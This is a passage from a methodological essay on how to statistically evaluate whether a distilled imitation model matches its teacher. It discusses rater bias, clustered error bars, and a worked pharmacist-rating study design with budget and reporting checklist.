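Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 ratings that are not ties. In his example, one model wins 56% of 50 ratings, which implies that the full study needs 731 ratings for 90% power. But the 95% confidence interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%, so the study might need fewer than 70 ratings, or there might be no difference to detect. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter and use the pilot to estimate how often raters declare ties and how long they take.

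Lee is right to warn that an inconclusive result often means too few ratings rather than equal models. In six of the 34 model pairs he examined on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes, the winner took at most 60% of the non-tied votes. The typical pair among those six would have needed about 500 votes for 90% power. Raters may well find an imitation model and its teacher this close.

Studies that rank many systems need a different calculation. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated a study with 24 systems and 30 comparisons per participant, and found that at least 80 participants were needed for a 90% chance of recovering the ranking. In their speech study, Anand and colleagues found that the ranking settled after about 200 raters with five systems and about 100 with seven. They counted a ranking as settled once it closely matched the one from all their raters.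 A settled ranking isn't necessarily correct, because it will reflect any bias the raters share.

### Why more raters do not remove a bias

Raters who miss the errors may share a preference, such as for longer answers, rather than flip a fair coin, which is what Aczel and colleagues assume raters do when they aren't making an informed judgement. An imitation model can be wordier than its teacher. In the study by Min and colleagues, Vicuna's biographies made more claims on average than ChatGPT's.

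Suppose raters who notice no error pick the teacher only 45% of the time. The teacher's share of wins is then

ed + 0.45 × (1 − ed).

With e = 0.4, raters prefer the teacher 47% of the time when they notice one error in ten and 63% when they notice eight in ten. The raters who notice fewer errors therefore now prefer the worse model. The 45% is an assumption, since no study seems to have measured whether raters lean towards a copy or its teacher, and the lean could also favour the teacher.

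In this example, the lean and the noticed errors cancel out when raters notice about 23% of the errors. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported roughly one factual error for every five that the researchers found. If they judged pairs in the same way, they would choose the teacher and the copy almost equally often, even though the copy has errors in 40% more of its answers.

Collecting more ratings does not correct this lean toward the copy. About 2,500 ratings from the weaker raters would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant win for the copy. Majority voting increases the copy's advantage. If three weak raters judge each pair, the teacher wins the majority in about 46% of pairs instead of 47%. With 101 raters per pair, it wins in only about 31%, because the lean gives the copy nearly every pair in which few raters notice an error.

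### Margins of error when prompts and raters repeat

The sample sizes above assume independent ratings. In practice, several people rate the same pair and each person rates many pairs, so two ratings often share a prompt or a rater. If a prompt suits the teacher, all of its ratings will probably favour the teacher. A rater who likes long answers will probably favour them in every pair.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how large the effect can be on tests with known answers. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, and allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. With a standard error three times as large, the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

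Miller's formula covers one kind of grouping, but ratings have two. A useful approximation for planning is

effective ratings = n / (1 + a × r₁ + b × r₂),

where n is the number of ratings, a is the average number of other ratings of the same prompt, and b is the average number of other ratings by the same rater. The correlation between two ratings is r₁ if they share a prompt and r₂ if they share a rater.

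Suppose 20 raters each judge 30 pairs, with three raters per pair, for 600 ratings of 200 pairs. Then a is 2 and b is 29. If r₁ is 0.3 and r₂ is 0.02, the 600 ratings contain as much information as 600 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.58) = 275 independent ones. The margin of error around a 50% result is then 5.9 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for 600 independent ratings.

Spreading the same number of ratings over more prompts and raters makes the estimate more precise. If 60 raters each judged ten pairs and no two raters judged the same pair, the 600 ratings would be as precise as about 508 independent ratings. But the evaluator could no longer measure agreement between raters or settle disputed pairs, so two ratings per prompt are often a good compromise.

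Lee found that shared prompts had almost no effect in Chatbot Arena. Visitors there write their own prompts and hardly any prompt appears twice, so this finding does not apply to a planned evaluation.

For the final result, the evaluator can calculate a confidence interval with a bootstrap. A program randomly draws prompts and, separately, raters, both with replacement. It then recalculates the teacher's lead from the drawn raters' ratings of the drawn prompts, counting a rating twice if its prompt was drawn twice. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval is usually slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow. The bootstrap does not work well with only a few raters. With three, as in the check by Weng and colleagues, it is better to report each rater's result.

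Tests with known answers allow a gain in precision, because every model answers the same questions. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of two models' scores and r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂).

In the earlier example, imitation raised a model's score on 1,000 questions from 24% to 30%. An r of 0.5 narrows the margin of error on that rise from about ±4 percentage points to ±2.7. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates paired and clustered confidence intervals from a table of per-question results.

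### Planning one evaluation

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on a larger model's answers and claims that it answers patients' questions about medicines as well as the larger model does. An outside evaluator wants to check this claim. The numbers in this example are invented.

The evaluator first states a testable claim that pharmacists who read both models' answers to questions patients have put to a medicines helpline will prefer the teacher's in fewer than 60% of comparisons, excluding ties. The 60% limit is a judgement about how much difference matters, and the evaluator publishes it before seeing any results. To confirm the claim, the whole 95% interval must lie below 60%. If the models are equally good, about 196 independent ratings give an 80% chance of confirming it.

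A copy could meet a limit on preferences and still sometimes recommend a dangerous dose, so for medical advice the evaluator also requires that the copy make no more dangerous errors than its teacher. This condition is harder to test, because even if pharmacists find no dangerous error in 240 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

#### Prompts

Two pharmacists who will not rate any answers choose 240 questions from the helpline's records before either model has answered them. Half are about common medicines that the imitation data covers well, and the rest are about rarer ones. The evaluator removes personal details and searches the imitation data for similar questions.

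If the teacher wins 52% of comparisons on common medicines and 66% on rare ones, it wins 59% overall, and detecting that difference takes about 242 independent ratings. Testing only rare medicines would take 77. Lee proves that no way of distributing ratings among prompts helps much when the difference is spread evenly across them, but that focusing on certain kinds of prompt can help when the difference is concentrated there. An imitation model's weaknesses are probably concentrated in this way. The overall figure should still weight common and rare medicines by how often patients ask about each.

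Lee also recommends curated prompts, arguing that they produce larger differences between models. His results don't clearly support this, since the median difference was slightly smaller on the curated benchmark than on Chatbot Arena.

#### Raters

Twelve pharmacists each rate 40 pairs, giving 480 ratings, two for every pair. If a quarter are ties, 360 remain. On average, each remaining rating shares its prompt with 0.75 others and its rater with about 29. With r₁ = 0.4 for ratings that share a prompt and r₂ = 0.01 for ratings that share a rater, the 360 ratings are equivalent to 360 / (1 + 0.30 + 0.29) ≈ 226 independent ratings, slightly more than the 196 needed.

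The evaluator also recruits 120 lay readers, who each rate ten pairs, so every pair gets five lay ratings. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also used more lay judges than experts, with five lay judges and three experts per pair. The lay ratings are cheap, and they show whether patients would notice a gap that pharmacists find.

To measure detection rates, the evaluator hides extra pairs with planted errors among the real ones, four for each pharmacist and one for each lay reader. This gives the pharmacists 48 chances in total to notice an error and the lay readers 120, which is enough to compare the groups but too few to judge individuals.

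#### Blinding and format

A colleague who is not a rater removes the models' names, displays all answers in the same font, randomizes their order and keeps the key. The raters learn only that the study compares two assistants. After rating the last pair, they guess which answers came from the larger model so that the evaluator can calculate a blinding index.

Every rater first chooses one of four options: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are bad. The software locks that choice. Pharmacists then mark major errors and omissions, cite a source for each, and record a second choice. After choosing, lay readers score only how clear each answer was. The main analysis uses the pharmacists' second choice and the lay readers' only choice. The evaluator also writes this down in advance.

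#### Tests

The two pharmacists who chose the prompts also write 700 short questions whose answers are in a standard drug reference. The base model, the imitation model and the teacher all answer them with search off. This is enough questions to rule out a five-point gap between two models with 80% power, if both score around 70% and their scores have a correlation of 0.5.

Sampling several answers to each question reduces noise further. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, four answers per question halve the variance. A model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against lowering it just to make the scores steadier, because this can change the average score and even increase the variance.

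#### Budget

Pharmacists earn $60 an hour in this example and lay readers $15. A pharmacist takes 12 minutes per pair and a lay reader four.

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts and planting errors | 40 | $2,400 |
| Writing 700 test questions | 47 | $2,820 |
| Training and pilot for 12 pharmacists | 24 | $1,440 |
| Pharmacists' ratings (528 pairs) | 106 | $6,340 |
| Third opinion on 72 disputed pairs | 14 | $860 |
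| Lay readers' ratings (1,320 pairs) | 88 | $1,320 |
| Recruitment platform's fee | | $440 |
| Total | | $15,620 |

Dropping the lay readers and using an existing factual test would save about $4,600, but the evaluator should not save money by rushing the pharmacists. A stricter limit would cost much more, because ruling out a teacher's share of 55% instead of 60% takes four times as many independent ratings.

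### Reading the results

The three kinds of evidence will not always agree. In this table, "parity" means that the interval lies within the limit set in advance, not merely that the difference is not statistically significant.

| Lay readers | Experts | Factual test | Likely explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Teacher better | Parity or gap | Lay readers miss errors, or experts value something lay readers do not | Whether the marked errors are factual, and how many planted errors each group noticed |
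| Parity | Parity | Gap | The prompts needed little of the knowledge tested, experts missed errors, or the test penalized the copy's format | Results on rare topics, planted errors, and replies that the test marked wrong |
| Teacher better | Parity | Parity | The teacher is easier to read, or lay readers recognized it | Clarity scores, answer length and the blinding index |
| Parity | Parity | Parity | The copy matches its teacher on this kind of question | Whether the experts noticed most planted errors, and whether the result holds on new prompts |

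Chakrabarty and Dhillon found a pattern like the one in the first row when they studied fiction, though the models they tested were not copies of a stronger model. Before fine-tuning, experts chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while lay judges chose it in 44.0%, which is not clearly different from half.

The third row is a reason not to rely only on expert judges. A pharmacist may consider two answers equally correct when one is full of terms that patients don't understand. If lay readers prefer the teacher for that reason, the copy is a worse product for them, even though its answers are equally correct.

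Suppose the example produces these results.

| Raters | Teacher wins | Copy wins | Ties | Teacher's lead | Planted errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers (1,200 ratings) | 34% | 32% | 34% | 2 points | 12 of 120 |
| Pharmacists (480 ratings) | 46% | 29% | 25% | 17 points | 38 of 48 |

The developer could truthfully advertise that patients rated the copy "equal or better" 66% of the time. But the pharmacists preferred the teacher in 61% of comparisons that were not ties, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 68%. They therefore judged the teacher better, and the claim is not confirmed. The claim isn't clearly refuted either, because part of the interval lies below 60%.

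The planted errors help explain why the two groups differ. Pharmacists noticed 79% of them, so in the simple model the 17-point lead in their ratings implies that the copy made extra errors in about 22% of pairs. Lay readers noticed only 10%, so the same error rate predicts a lead of about two points in their ratings, which matches the result. This does not prove the explanation, because planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. The errors that pharmacists marked are a more direct check. If they appear in far fewer than 22% of the copy's answers, something else affected the pharmacists' choices.

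On the factual test, the base model scores 60%, the copy 62% and the teacher 71%. The copy is nine points behind its teacher, with a margin of about 3.5 points. Imitation has closed less than a fifth of the gap between the base model and the teacher. This is the pattern in the first row of the outcome table, with a gap on the test as well. The evaluator would conclude that the copy reads about as well to patients as the teacher does but gives less reliable information.

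### What a report should disclose

Readers can check such a conclusion only if the report includes enough detail. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether rewritten legal sentences keep their meaning, includes a completed questionnaire about its human evaluation, which states that the five evaluators were paid experts and that the statistical power for comparing the two best automatic measures was 0.33. At that power, the comparison had about a two-in-three chance of missing the assumed difference, which readers need to know before they treat a null result as evidence of equality.

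A report on an imitation model should state:

- the exact versions of the base model, imitation model and teacher, their settings, and the source and amount of the imitation data
- the claim, the smallest gap that mattered, and when the evaluator fixed them
- who chose the prompts and how, how many there were of each kind, which ones the evaluator removed, and how much they overlapped with the imitation data
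- how many raters took part, their qualifications and pay, how the evaluator recruited them, and whether they knew the researchers
- the full instructions, the time spent per comparison, and what raters could look up
- what raters knew about the models and the purpose of the study, and what they guessed afterwards
- wins, ties and losses for each group of raters and each kind of prompt, with "both good" and "both bad" kept apart
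- the rule for combining several raters' verdicts, and how often raters agreed
- confidence intervals, and how they allow for repeated prompts and raters
- how many planted errors each group noticed, and how often it objected to correct answers
- every dangerous error, with its source, for both models
- all three models' scores on each factual test
- the name of any model judge, its relation to the teacher, and how often its verdict changed with the order of the answers
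- anything the evaluator changed after seeing results

The evaluator should also publish the answers and, where privacy allows, the anonymized individual ratings. Other researchers could then recalculate the intervals, count ties differently, or show the same pairs to other raters.
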